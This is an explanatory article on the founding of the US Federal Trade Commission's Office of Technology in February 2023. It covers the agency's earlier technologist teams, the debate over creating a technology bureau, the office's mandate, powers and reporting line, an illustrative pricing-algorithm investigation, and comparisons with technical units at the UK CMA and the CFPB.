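# The Founding of the FTC's Office of Technology in February 2023

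## The FTC and its technologists before 2023

The Office of Technology is a unit of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law across most of the economy and shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice. The FTC announced the office on 17 February 2023, under its chair Lina Khan, to bring engineers, data scientists and artificial intelligence specialists into its investigations and policy work. The agency had hired its first technologists (staff with technical skills who work on legal and policy matters) around 2010, but it had never employed more than about ten at a time, and most of them served only one part of the agency.

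### What the FTC does and how it brings a case

The FTC describes its two primary missions as protecting competition and protecting consumers. The first covers mergers and conduct that harm competition. The second covers "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

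The Commission, which has up to five commissioners including a chair, makes the FTC's decisions. The *Federal Trade Commission Act* (2020 text) lets the remaining commissioners exercise all of the Commission's powers when a seat is vacant. Three bureaus do most of the agency's work. The FTC told Congress in May 2019 that the Bureau of Competition and the Bureau of Consumer Protection investigate and bring cases, with support from the Bureau of Economics. The agency also has offices such as the Office of General Counsel and the Office of Policy Planning.

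Investigations usually begin out of public view. To get evidence, staff can issue a civil investigative demand, a legally enforceable order. Like a subpoena, it can compel existing documents and testimony, but it can also require a company to write reports, answer questions and hand over physical objects (FTC, 2025). In a technology case, someone at the agency has to know which records to request. A company that objects can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand, and if it refuses to comply, the Commission can go to federal court.

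The FTC can also question companies it does not suspect of anything. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission order firms to answer written questions about their business and practices, and use the answers to study a whole industry. One such study led to a 2016 report on companies that assert patents. A firm that ignores an order receives a notice, and if it still has not complied thirty days later, it faces a penalty for each day of default.

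The Commission can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The company may settle by consenting to an order, without admitting liability, and the Commission normally takes public comment for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. A company that fights the charges goes to trial before an administrative law judge, and can then appeal to the full Commission and to a federal court of appeals. The Commission can also ask a federal district court directly for an injunction. The remedy is what the order requires the company to do or stop doing. If the company breaks a final order, a court can impose civil penalties for each violation.

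Remedies also require technical knowledge, and the agency relied heavily on outsiders for it. David Vladeck, a law professor, directed the Bureau of Consumer Protection when the Commission drafted its first Facebook and Google orders. He told a Senate committee in *Testimony of David C. Vladeck* (2021) that the orders made each company hire an independent assessor to check its compliance, mainly because the FTC lacked the staff to do it. Facebook's 2019 order called for a first assessment within six months and another every two years. Ashkan Soltani, a former FTC chief technologist, told the same hearing in *Testimony of Ashkan Soltani* (2021) that the agency received these assessments only if it asked for them, and that its staff rarely had time to ask.

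### A small team inside Consumer Protection

Soltani was one of the first two technologists the FTC hired for privacy work, in 2010. They joined the Division of Privacy and Identity Protection, part of the Bureau of Consumer Protection. By his account, he started with small parts of cases and was soon deeply involved in nearly every one, including the agency's first major cases against Twitter, Google and Facebook.

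At about the same time, Chairman Jon Leibowitz chose Edward Felten as the FTC's first chief technologist. Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, was already a part-time consultant to the agency. He took a one-year leave from the university and started in January 2011, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly (2010). His job was to advise on technology and policy, without an office of engineers to direct, and Leibowitz expected him to help with online privacy recommendations and enforcement.

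In 2012, the FTC created the Mobile Technology Unit, part of its Bureau of Consumer Protection. The unit dealt with consumer issues on mobile devices, including children's privacy and the use of shoppers' data, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Starts Up New Tech Research Office*. Its main products included reports on children's apps and mobile shopping, according to the legal blog Password Protected (2015).

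The FTC replaced its mobile unit with the Office of Technology Research and Investigation on 23 March 2015, the date given in Hunton's *FTC Forms Office of Technology Research and Investigation* (2015). The new office had a much wider remit, and the FTC listed data security, connected cars, smart homes, algorithmic transparency and new payment methods among its subjects. The agency also announced a two-year technology policy fellowship, a research coordinator and an internship program. Kristin Cohen, who had led the mobile unit, took charge of the new office.

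The office's technologists supported investigations and produced original research. The agency also had a Tech Lab, which gave investigators undercover internet access and tools for capturing evidence. This description comes from NetChoice (2020), a technology trade association that cited the office and the lab as proof that the government was already overseeing the industry. The office also trained colleagues and briefed them on topics such as advertising markets and deepfake detection.

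Although the office covered a broad range of subjects, it stayed in the Bureau of Consumer Protection. Soltani, who helped to create it as chief technologist, had wanted a division that could serve the entire agency. Instead he got a team within the bureau's IT staff, alongside the people who maintained the computers for litigation. He blamed "political pressures" for this, without saying whose, and he thought it cut the technologists off from the officials who made decisions. Soltani was lobbying for a new bureau when he said so, and the FTC's 2015 announcement had presented the location simply as a continuation of the mobile unit. But he knew the office firsthand, and his point about reporting lines is hard to dismiss.

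### The vacant post and the competition side

By the spring of 2019 the FTC had no chief technologist. A member of Congress raised this with Chairman Joseph Simons at a hearing on 8 May, and said the agency had five staff identified as technologists and 40 working full time on privacy and data security (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). Britain's data protection regulator had about 500 employees. Both FTC figures matched those in a letter from Simons, which The Washington Post's *The Technology 202* (2019) had reported in April.

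The lack of a chief technologist did not seem to hold Simons back. He had convened hearings on whether antitrust rules needed updating for the digital age and had asked for more money to protect privacy, and Marketplace (2019) suggested that he was perhaps not waiting for instructions from one. He still wanted more technologists, and in September 2019 he told a House committee that he would spend part of any additional money on hiring them (Simons, 2019).

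Meanwhile the Bureau of Competition had built a technology unit made up almost entirely of lawyers. In February 2019 the FTC (2019) announced a Technology Task Force of about 17 attorneys and one Technology Fellow, who would provide technical help. The task force monitored technology markets, investigated conduct that might harm competition, and advised colleagues on technology mergers, including completed ones. On 1 October it became a permanent division, the Technology Enforcement Division. In its notice of the change, the FTC described the work of the division's attorneys but did not mention technologists.

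### Khan's first steps

Khan became chair in June 2021, and Erie Meyer joined as chief technologist that month. Meyer left in October for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, then led by Rohit Chopra, whom she had advised when he was an FTC commissioner. Her deputy, Stephanie Nguyen, became acting chief technologist. Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants* counted nine technologists at the agency at this point, including Nguyen. Some evaluated companies' code or checked whether the claims in a legal complaint were technically sound. Others helped lawyers with market studies for the agency's competition work.

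Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, a former policy director of the Office of Technology Research and Investigation, was not surprised by the small number. He told Digiday that the FTC "has struggled to bring on a lot of technologists for years," and the available counts support this.

| Year | Technologists on staff | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2, the first hired for privacy work | Soltani |
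| 2014 | 2, including the chief technologist | Soltani |
| 2016 | about 10 | Soltani |
| 2019 | 5 | Simons, in his letter to Congress |
| 2021 | 9 | Digiday |

These figures come from different people, who may have defined "technologist" differently, so the apparent halving between 2016 and 2019 is uncertain. The upper limit is more certain, since Vladeck also believed that the FTC had never had more than ten at once, "and probably far fewer". Germany's data protection authorities had 99 technical specialists and Ireland's had 28, according to figures from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that Digiday reproduced. Those authorities work only on data protection, whereas the FTC's nine also had other work to cover.

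Pay was part of the difficulty. Technology companies paid far more than the FTC, and Vladeck pointed out that even federal financial regulators could offer higher salaries. Jessica Rich, another former director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, told Digiday that a technologist with few technical colleagues had no career path at the agency and eventually left for a better one. Soltani also complained about the conflict-of-interest rules. As the FTC read them, technologists who left could not work on any matter they had handled at the agency, even for a state attorney general, while lawyers and economists faced no such bar. Some technologists therefore stepped back from active cases to protect their job prospects.

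Khan also set up what the FTC called an informal AI Strategy Group, which worked with the chief technologist and the agency's existing technologists. Three of its four named members came from the AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University: Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who had earlier founded a research group at Google. The fourth was Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University. All four joined the Office of Policy Planning, where they could advise on both of the agency's missions. Their backgrounds were mostly in law, policy and social research, so the group added more to the FTC's advice on AI than to its capacity for technical investigations.

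Nguyen became chief technologist in her own right on 3 October 2022. She specialized in designing interfaces and studying how people use them, according to her FTC biography. She had built public services at the White House's U.S. Digital Service. As a researcher at Consumer Reports and the MIT Media Lab, she had investigated hidden fees in food delivery apps and privacy harms from mental health apps.

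### A bureau of technology, or technologists in every bureau

Proposals for a larger technology unit had circulated for years. MLex's *Debate erupts over creating separate FTC tech bureau* (2019) reported that Simons considered a separate Bureau of Technology soon after he joined the agency. MLex's *Standalone FTC tech bureau seen as good idea, but experts spot pitfalls* reported that former commissioner Terrell McSweeny favored one. A bureau would have given technologists the same standing as the agency's economists.

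A rival proposal, in Lincoln Network's *Building Technical Expertise in the Federal Trade Commission* (2019), was to place technologists throughout the FTC's three existing bureaus, close to actual cases. The policy group's letter to Senate appropriators asked for money to hire ten to fifteen of them. It cited a dispute with Apple over purchases by children, which turned on whether Apple had acted reasonably in letting users buy again within fifteen minutes without re-entering a password. That was a question about product design as much as law. Lincoln Network wanted the agency to choose its cases better and to weigh the costs and benefits of design decisions, not necessarily to bring or win more cases.

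In 2021, Soltani proposed a Bureau of Technology and Data Protection, modeled on the Bureau of Economics. It would do its own research and lend staff to other bureaus when needed for a case. Lincoln Network also wanted technologists working on live cases, but the two differed over where in the agency those technologists should belong. A separate bureau would give them the colleagues Rich had said they lacked, but Soltani warned that it could also become another silo.

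Members of Congress from both parties proposed versions of a new bureau:

- Senator Maria Cantwell's 2019 privacy bill would have created one for privacy, data security and technology.
- In September 2021 House Democrats added $1 billion over ten years for a new privacy and data security bureau to the Build Back Better Act, President Biden's large spending bill.
- House Republicans drafted a privacy bill with a bureau of at least 250 people, at least 25 of them technologists, as Washington Examiner's *House GOP calls for new 250-person Bureau of Consumer Privacy* reported.
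- The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have set up a "Bureau of Technology" by name, according to Hendrix (2022), in *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act*. Senator Ron Wyden, one of its sponsors, introduced it again in June 2025, and congress.wiki's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) shows no progress since.

Each proposed bureau was one provision in a much larger bill, and none of those bills became law. Vladeck said the FTC had not created a technology bureau on its own because it was wary of doing so without more resources, though many senior staff had wanted one for some time.

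In the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2023 Congressional Budget Justification* (2022), sent to Congress on 28 March 2022, Khan asked for $490 million and 1,440 full-time equivalents (FTE, the agency's unit for counting staff), up from 1,140. Twenty-five of the new positions were for the Office of Policy Planning. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Takeaways from the FTC's 2023 Budget Proposal*, expected most of them to go to data analysts, financial analysts and technologists. The request also included $2 million for technology consultants to fill in until the technologists arrived.

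The FTC argued that permanent staff would build up knowledge from one project to the next and reduce its dependence on outside experts. Staff analysts could take over some of the early work that an expert witness's team usually does, but the agency did not expect to replace most of its spending on experts, partly because antitrust trials need economists to testify. The plan would have made Policy Planning, traditionally a small office that produced studies and reports under the chair's direction, a shared technical resource for both missions. In February 2023 the commissioners voted instead to give the technologists their own office, with the promise of a larger staff.

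## What the Commission created in February 2023

All four commissioners then in office voted to create the Office of Technology on 16 February 2023, according to Nextgov's *FTC Launches New Office of Technology for 'In-House Skills'*, and the agency announced it the next day. One of them, the Republican Christine Wilson, had said two days before the vote that she would soon resign in protest at Khan's leadership. In its press release, the FTC promised the office "dedicated staff and resources" and named Stephanie Nguyen, already the agency's chief technologist, to lead it.

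Nguyen told Popular Science for *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* that she planned to hire about 12 people, which would roughly double the number of technologists at the agency. That implies a total of about 24, or about one in fifty FTC employees, since the agency's staffing history lists 1,217 full-time equivalents for fiscal year 2023. The office itself may have been smaller, since some technologists worked in the bureaus.

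In the FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, a post she wrote for the launch, Nguyen listed the specialisms she was after:

- data security
- software engineering
- data science
- digital markets
- artificial intelligence and machine learning
- human-computer interaction design, which deals with how people use interfaces

She also told Popular Science that she wanted experts on advertising technology and on augmented and virtual reality. Her examples of the work suggest why the list was so broad: testing whether a product sold as AI did what its maker claimed, tracing how companies collect and sell location data, and examining subscriptions that take seconds to start and are nearly impossible to cancel. She wanted people who could explain these subjects to lawyers and find the key facts in a pile of dense documents.

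It is less clear how the FTC paid for the new staff. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2024 Congressional Budget Justification* (2023), which Khan sent to Congress on 13 March 2023, requested 310 more full-time equivalents. Its breakdown by bureau and office has no entry for the Office of Technology and accounts for 307 of the posts, so at most three could have been for the office. The agency wanted some of the new staff in the two enforcement bureaus to help it understand technological issues in their cases, but it did not say how many would be technologists. The FTC presumably paid for the first hires from its existing budget, which had grown from $376.5 million in fiscal year 2022 to $430 million in 2023.

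A later budget request asked for more staff for the office, citing the fast pace of AI development, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. But the budget tables in the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* and *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* don't count the office's staff separately, so its size is hard to track from outside the agency.

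### The three parts of the mandate

The FTC gave the office three jobs: supporting enforcement, advising on policy and research, and highlighting market trends. It described them briefly in the press release and more fully in the March budget document.

Nguyen called enforcement the top priority. According to the press release, this meant helping to develop investigative techniques, analyzing the data and documents that companies hand over, and helping to design remedies. In the budget document, technologists would also help write civil investigative demands, before any evidence had arrived. They would help develop the theory of the case, meaning the account of what the company did and why that was illegal. If the case went to court, they could serve as expert witnesses or help find outside ones.

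The FTC still expected to need outside experts. In the same document, it asked for $15 million for expert witnesses in competition cases because it had more complex investigations and lawsuits.

The office would contribute to policy and research through 6(b) studies, reports, policy statements and briefings for Congress. The budget document also listed technical advice on bills and work with foreign regulators through the FTC's Office of International Affairs. Nguyen's examples included explaining new uses of blockchain and examining design features that keep children online longer.

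The office's third job, according to the February press release, was to "highlight" trends and best practices through workshops, research conferences and consultations. The March budget document added learning from outside experts about emerging technologies and using that knowledge in the Commission's own work. Nguyen's team had already done some public work of this kind, such as blog posts on the Log4j security vulnerability and on how companies should tell people about data breaches.

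### A hypothetical case: the pricing algorithm

In an interview for Marketplace's *How the FTC's new technology office will regulate Big Tech* (2023), Nguyen described how technologists would take part in a case. The example below follows her steps with an imaginary company and made-up numbers.

Suppose an online grocer tells customers that its prices depend only on demand. Some customers complain that people in the next town pay less for the same basket at the same hour, and the Bureau of Consumer Protection opens an investigation.

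The case first goes through triage. Nguyen wanted her office and the bureaus to sort through casework together at fixed points, though she did not explain how they would choose which cases got a technologist. This case would be a good candidate because the lawyers can see that prices differ, but they need to know how the software works to find out why.

A technologist then helps the lawyers write the civil investigative demand. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the demand must describe each class of material definitely enough for the company to identify it. A request for "all documents about pricing" could produce a million emails and still miss the algorithm. Nguyen's version was more precise. She would ask how the company develops and uses its pricing models, and then ask for the inputs, variables and parameters of the algorithms:

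- **Inputs** are the data that go into the algorithm, such as the shopper's address and the time of day.
- **Variables** are the quantities it works with, such as whether a rival store is nearby.
- **Parameters** are the numbers that set how much each variable counts.

The demand might also cover A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows users different versions of a page and compares what they do. Such tests were part of the FTC's case against Credit Karma, which settled for $3 million in 2022 over claims that it had misled people into applying for credit cards many would never get.

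The grocer may object that five years of pricing records is too much. A technologist can help judge whether one complete month would be enough to answer the question, and the lawyers can then negotiate a narrower demand.

Suppose the records show that the grocer prices a $20 basket like this:

price = $20 × (1 + 0.10 × D + 0.05 × F)

D is 1 when demand is high and 0 otherwise. F is 1 when the shopper lives far from a rival store and 0 otherwise. D and F are variables, and 0.10 and 0.05 are parameters. When demand is high, a shopper who lives near a rival store pays $22 and one who lives far away pays $23. The extra dollar comes from F, which does not depend on demand.

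The technologist would check the formula against actual sales, because the company's description of its system could be incomplete or out of date. A real pricing model might also have thousands of parameters that nobody can interpret one by one. In that case, the technologist could suggest running the model twice on the same basket and changing only the address.

If the results hold up, the lawyers have evidence that the grocer's statement was false, but they still have to meet the rest of the legal test for deception. If the grocer had never said that prices depended only on demand, the lawyers would need a different legal theory, because charging more in one town than another is not deceptive in itself.

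The last step is the remedy. The lawyers might want an order that stops the grocer from using a shopper's location to set prices. But the grocer could use delivery time as a proxy for distance and charge much the same prices without using an address. A technologist might suggest an order that lists the inputs the grocer may use and requires it to record every change to the model, so that someone can later check whether it complied.

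### A real technical remedy: Drizly

The FTC's order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, contains such terms. It dates from 10 January 2023, five weeks before the vote to create the office, and followed security failures that exposed the data of 2.5 million people. Nguyen cited it in her launch post as an example of how technologists were already helping with remedies.

One requirement she cited was multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. Multi-factor authentication requires another proof of identity in addition to a password. If that proof is a code sent by text message, a fake login page can collect the code along with the password. A physical security key can prevent this because it responds only to the genuine site. An order that required "multi-factor authentication" without specifying resistance to phishing would have allowed text-message codes.

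Drizly also had to publish and follow a schedule for how long it would keep data. The FTC put a similar term in its order against Chegg, an education company, the same month. A published schedule gives the agency specific terms to enforce, while a promise of "reasonable" data practices is more open to dispute. The agency obtained both orders with the technologists it already had, so the orders are evidence of what technical staff can contribute, but not of what the new office added.

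### A central team lent to the bureaus

Nguyen described the office as a "centralized team" that the FTC would deploy wherever it needed technical skills. Its technologists would have colleagues and a manager in their own field, but would work on cases with lawyers from the Bureaus of Competition and Consumer Protection. She also expected to keep working with the technologists already in the bureaus. The design borrowed from both older proposals, Soltani's for a central unit and Lincoln Network's for technologists spread through the agency.

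Samuel Levine, director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote in the FTC's *Looking back* that many roles of the bureau's Office of Technology Research and Investigation would pass to the new office. That unit had once posted fake customer data online to see how quickly thieves would try to use it, and they did so after nine minutes. Levine did not say how many people would move or whether the unit would close. The FTC also did not explain in its launch documents who would decide which bureau got a specialist when both wanted the same one.

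### Whom it reports to, and what it can do alone

The Commission added the office to the agency's rules after a 3-0 vote, and the notice was published on 5 July (Federal Register, 2023). The current rules list it among the staff units that report directly to the chair and, through the chair, to the Commission (CustomsMobile, *Title 16*). This reporting line dealt with Soltani's complaint that the FTC had kept its technologists too far from decision-makers.

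The Office of Policy Planning is on the same list, but the Bureau of Economics is not, because the rules class it as one of the agency's "principal units", along with the two enforcement bureaus. Yet the bureau's work is closer to the Office of Technology's, since its economists advise the Commission on all its functions and help the enforcement bureaus investigate and try cases. The bureau is also much better established. In March 2023 the FTC asked for 26 more posts for the bureau, slightly more than the total number of technologists the agency expected to have after the first round of hiring.

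The Office of Technology cannot open an investigation on its own authority. The Commission can, and it has given senior officials in the Bureau of Competition, the Bureau of Consumer Protection and the regional offices limited power to do so. The chief technologist does not have this delegated power, and neither do the heads of Policy Planning and the Bureau of Economics. Technologists who find something suspicious in their own research therefore have to persuade a bureau or the Commission to investigate.

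They cannot issue a civil investigative demand either. Only the Commission or a commissioner can sign one, and a Commission resolution must first authorize its use. But the July 2023 rule lets the chief technologist and the deputy approve changes to what a demand requires a company to hand over and extend certain deadlines. They can do the same for the orders the FTC uses in 6(b) studies. The Commission said it wanted to put them on an equal footing with officials such as the head of Policy Planning.

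| | Office of Technology | Office of Policy Planning | Bureau of Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Technical help with cases, policy and research | Long-range competition and consumer policy | Economic advice and help with cases |
| Status in the FTC's rules | Staff unit reporting to the chair | Staff unit reporting to the chair | Principal unit |
| Can its head open an investigation? | No | No | No |
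| Can its head change the terms of a demand? | Yes, since 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| New posts requested in March 2023 | None listed | 30 | 26 |

The FTC now mainly wanted attorneys for Policy Planning, to work on 6(b) studies and new rules. The new office seems to have replaced the previous year's plan to put shared technical staff in Policy Planning.

### A Commission vote, not a statute

The office's legal basis is the February vote and the rules that the Commission adopted afterward. In those rules, the FTC cited no law that created the office, only its general power to make rules and the law that requires federal agencies to publish how they are organized. It did not have to invite public comment, because the changes concerned only its own procedures. A later Commission could presumably remove the office from the rules the same way. If Congress had passed one of the bills for a technology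 bureau, abolishing that bureau would have taken another act of Congress.

The chair also has considerable control without a Commission vote. *Reorganization Plan No. 8 of 1950* lets the chair appoint and supervise staff, divide work among the agency's units and oversee spending, within the Commission's general policies. The Commission decides how to divide money among major programs and must approve the heads of "major administrative units". The plan does not define that phrase, and the FTC did not say in 2023 whether the Office of Technology was one, so it is unclear whether a chair could appoint a chief technologist or close the office without the other commissioners' approval. A chair could more easily shrink the office by leaving vacancies unfilled.

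## The case Khan and Nguyen made for experts on staff

Khan and Nguyen both defended the office in public, but with different arguments. Khan wrote and spoke mostly about power, and wanted the FTC to act on a new technology before a few companies controlled it. Nguyen focused more on the daily work of investigations and on who would know what to ask a company for.

### Khan on acting early

In the FTC's press release, Khan called the office a "natural next step" for an agency that had been building internal expertise for more than a century. She had been moving in this direction since at least September 2021, when she sent staff a memo on her priorities. She wanted the agency to understand companies' behavior more rigorously and empirically and to anticipate problems, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Chair Lina Khan Outlines New Vision for the Agency*. The law firm Kelley Drye, in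 *FTC Chair Khan Unveils Her Plans for the Agency*, expected her to hire a larger share of non-lawyers, including technologists, analysts and outside experts. At that stage, Khan seems to have wanted more expertise of every kind, whether from staff or from outsiders.

Khan gave her fuller reasoning in a New York Times essay of 3 May 2023, *We Must Regulate A.I. Here’s How*. She compared generative AI with the rise of Facebook and Google in the mid-2000s. Their free services came to depend on tracking users, and a handful of companies secured their dominance by buying rivals or shutting them out. Khan blamed policy choices for this and thought better ones could prevent a repeat. She saw the same danger in AI, because a few companies control the cloud services, computing power and data that start-ups need. She also warned that AI would make fraud easier and that pricing software could help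 competitors collude. She thought existing law already covered all of these problems.

Khan did not mention the office or its technologists in the essay, and her history does not directly support hiring them. The FTC had a technologist on its first major Facebook and Google cases, and both companies kept growing. Laura Edelson, a former chief technologist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, described a link between expertise and enforcement in a podcast interview by Sherman, Meyer and colleagues (2025), *How Technologists Can Help Regulators with Erie Meyer and Laura Edelson*. She thought regulators had looked at the web companies of the 2000s, had not known how to tackle them, and had decided to wait and see. If she is right, an agency that understands a product early is more likely to act early, though it still needs the will to act, which technologists cannot supply.

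In a February 2024 speech to start-up founders and investors, *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan said the FTC's cases and policy work had "benefitted tremendously" from its technologists, though she did not name a case in which they had changed the result. She also wanted remedies with clear, simple rules, such as a ban on training AI models with people's health, location or browsing data. A rule like that works only if it fits how companies store and reuse data, which is a good reason for engineers to help lawyers draft it.

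### Nguyen on how investigations work

Nguyen's argument, in her launch post and two interviews, rests on four premises:

- Technology now changes faster and touches more of the FTC's cases.
- The agency cannot keep up by hiring experts one case at a time.
- The line between technology companies and other companies has blurred, so one team should serve both of the FTC's missions.
- Other enforcers had already hired technologists.

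Nguyen gave no count of the cases that needed technical help, but her AI examples in the FTC launch post make her claim about the pace of change plausible. One was checking whether an AI product is "snake oil", which is an ordinary deception case with a new kind of evidence. Another was software that evaluates teachers and can affect their pay and tenure. This case is harder because the software might do exactly what its seller promised and still treat some teachers unfairly. An investigator would have to find out how it scores teachers, and a teacher's complaint is unlikely to explain that. Edelson found a similar need at the Justice Department. Data-heavy cases in agriculture as well as in technology had outgrown the Antitrust Division's systems, and according to Meyer, she won a $44 million program to modernize them.

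Nguyen wrote that the FTC could not rely "solely" on engaging outside experts case by case. Lawyers usually bring in an outside expert after they have opened a case and worked out what sort of expert they need. By then the expert cannot help spot the case, and may be too late to help with the first demand for documents.

Erie Meyer, Nguyen's predecessor as chief technologist, described a case at an agency she did not name. The size of the fine depended partly on how many people had seen a web page, and the lawyers were sure that even the company could not know. Meyer opened the developer tools in her browser and showed them the code counting visitors. An outside expert could have done the same, but the lawyers had no reason to hire one for a question they thought no one could answer.

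On the same Sherman and colleagues podcast, Edelson made the more general point that software companies routinely keep detailed logs and a history of every change to their code, often for years, so the data that would answer a factual question almost certainly exists. A lawyer who does not know this may believe a company that denies having the data. Both women had held these jobs and were encouraging states to create more of them, so they were hardly neutral. They said that technologists on staff save money, but gave no figures. Still, the story about the web page is specific, and it shows a weakness in case-by-case hiring that a bigger budget for experts would not fix.

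Nguyen told Marketplace that it was hard to find a company that didn't use some technology in its business, and she gave health care and transportation as examples. A British case shows why one team might serve both the consumer protection and competition missions. Google planned to remove third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site, from its Chrome browser. The change promised more privacy, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) feared that it would also strengthen Google's own advertising business. Someone who understands online tracking can help assess both effects. *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* (Hunt, 2022) describes how three CMA technologists joined the antitrust team for this case.

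Stefan Hunt, who founded and led the CMA's data unit, also cautioned against taking the point about blurred lines too far. He said some of the authority's digital cases depended on a few contracts between companies and needed no technical help. The FTC also had to choose which cases got technical help. In *The Great Doing*, in June 2024, Nguyen put her team at about a dozen people, too few to join every case that involved software.

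### The radio precedent

Nguyen's main example of the century of expertise that Khan invoked was radio. In the 1930s, the FTC faced a flood of false advertising, much of it for health products. One company claimed that the magnetic field of its heating pad could cure rheumatism, and another sold a plaster that would supposedly dissolve bunion pain. The agency set up a Special Board of Investigation to review transcripts of radio advertisements. When a complaint came in, staff asked for copies of all the advertisements, a sample of the product and its formula. They then asked the Food and Drug Administration and the Public Health Service for scientific and medical opinions.

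The FTC worked out its own methods for collecting the evidence but got the science from others. This history supports the case for using experts more clearly than the case for hiring them. An opponent of the new office could cite it and suggest that the FTC borrow engineers from other agencies.

A fair reply is that a bunion plaster is easy to hand to a doctor, who can say whether it works, while a company's ranking or pricing algorithm stays on the company's computers. Staff need some technical knowledge just to request the right parts of it. But this reply does not cover every case, because an AI product that anyone can buy and try is a lot like the plaster, and an outside laboratory could test it.

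Nguyen later accepted borrowing experts as a stopgap. In *Working with Technologists*, a Georgetown Law guide for state enforcers, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2025) suggested that agencies without technologists seek help from universities or a state's digital service while they build a team.

### What other enforcers had built

The FTC said the office would bring it into line with other leading enforcers. Nguyen listed three US agencies and eight foreign countries as examples. The FTC may have been less far behind than this suggests, since in June 2022 Hunt had already counted it among the authorities with such a unit.

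Hunt's own unit is the best documented of them. By May 2019 it had recruited 15 data scientists in six months, according to the CMA (2019), and by June 2022 it had almost 50 staff. That total included specialists in digital forensics and in sorting electronic documents, whose work predated the unit, so it is not directly comparable with Nguyen's dozen.

One of its projects measured how much more search data Google had than Bing. The CMA obtained a week of British searches from both companies, scrambled so that staff could match identical searches without reading them. For the rarest 30% of Google's searches, Bing had seen only 0.95% of the same queries, while Google had seen over 30% of Bing's rare ones. The finding led the CMA's team to consider making Google share search data with competitors. During the pandemic, the unit also wrote software to sort complaints from the public, which peaked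 at more than 15,000 a week. This work led to several consumer cases.

Hunt was assessing a unit he had built, and he did not compare its cases with similar ones that had no technologists. He did acknowledge limits, writing that an economist or a lawyer could "absolutely" have understood the technology in the Google cookie case, but that people with the right background understood it faster and better. That claim is more modest and easier to believe than saying an agency cannot do without technologists.

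The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) offers weaker evidence. It began placing data scientists in its supervision and enforcement teams in February 2022, according to its *Technologists wanted*. That July it set out to add about 25 designers, engineers and other specialists, according to Nextgov's *CFPB expands technologist hiring program* (2022). The program was a year old when Nguyen cited the agency, and Meyer ran it, so it was partly the work of the same small circle. In *Public Interest Tech Jobs* (2024), the CFPB said its technologists were examining companies, supporting investigations and informing policy, but it did not report the results.

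More enforcers have followed since. The FTC and 24 international partners issued a joint statement in March 2024 on the need for technical staff, according to Nextgov's *Help wanted* (2024). The statement suggests that the agencies agree on the idea, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States’ Tech Hiring Push* (2025) offers something closer to evidence. It reports that at least six states were hiring technologists and that Oregon had modeled its approach on the FTC and the CFPB. An official at California's privacy agency credited teams of lawyers and technologists with moving its cases from mostly reading privacy policies to examining how companies' systems handled privacy requests, as it did in actions against Honda and the clothing company Todd Snyder. A compliance vendor even welcomed the hiring, because companies find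 precise questions easier to answer.

### Can the government hire them and keep them?

When Marketplace raised the problem of competing with private employers, Nguyen replied that the FTC would recruit by "leading with the mission" and offering hard, important problems. Later accounts mostly support her on the number of applicants. Meyer said that she got about a thousand applicants for every such job she posted. Hunt found hiring somewhat easier than he had expected, especially for junior posts. Edelson pointed out that many technologists have already turned down the highest salaries, as she did when she left industry for a university. Nguyen's hires fit that description fairly well. They included a data journalist who had covered algorithmic discrimination and a technologist who had streamlined the food stamp program's income checks.

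The CMA struggled to find people who had enough technical skill, wanted to read documents and could pick up competition law quickly. Managers were even harder to find. One senior post in algorithm assessment attracted a very large number of applicants, but Hunt still described the supply of people with the right combination of skills as thin.

Keeping technologists is the bigger problem for the FTC's argument, which depends on staff building up knowledge from one case to the next. In *Hiring technologists to protect consumers*, the CFPB recommended several hiring routes to other agencies, one of which allows only two-year appointments, extendable to four years in total. An antitrust lawsuit can last longer than that. Most of Hunt's technologists also did not expect careers in competition work. A technologist on a short appointment can still join a case early and ask the right questions, but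 the agency will lose much of what that person learns unless someone writes it down.

### A central team or technologists in the bureaus

The other practical worry was distance. Lawyers who do not know what they are missing may never call a central office, or may call it late. The three agencies handled this differently:

| Agency | Where the technologists sit | How they join cases |
|---|---|---|
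| FTC | A central office under the chair, plus some in the bureaus | The office lends them to the bureaus |
| CFPB | Inside Enforcement and Supervision | They work in case and project teams, and meet as a group under a chief technologist |
| CMA | A central unit under the chief economist | Most advise from outside the team, and some join it fully |

Hunt usually tried not to place people full time on a case, because it took up so much of their time and his data scientists wanted to write code, not sit in case meetings. He made exceptions where the technology mattered throughout the case, as with Google's cookies. The technical question was narrower when Facebook's owner, Meta, bought the image library Giphy. The CMA wanted to know whether Giphy's data would let Meta watch rival apps, and a data scientist could work on that without joining the case full time. The Dutch competition authority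 had spread about 20 data scientists through the agency and by 2022 was bringing them together in a single unit, which also suggests that scattering them has drawbacks.

Nguyen later advised doing some of both. The template accompanying the Georgetown guide (Georgetown Law, 2025) recommends having technologists in the agency's leadership and on case teams, in regular meetings from the start. It warns that they are much less useful when lawyers bring them in late. It also gives lawyers a list of tasks for each stage of a case, from checking whether a reported practice is technically possible to testing a redesigned cancellation page before it goes into a settlement.

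On this view, the office's place on the organization chart matters less than how early the lawyers consult it. The CMA's unit had an advantage because it belonged to the economists, who already sat on the case teams and could direct it to cases where it would be useful. The FTC's office instead had the few technologists already in the bureaus and the regular triage meetings that Nguyen was trying to set up.

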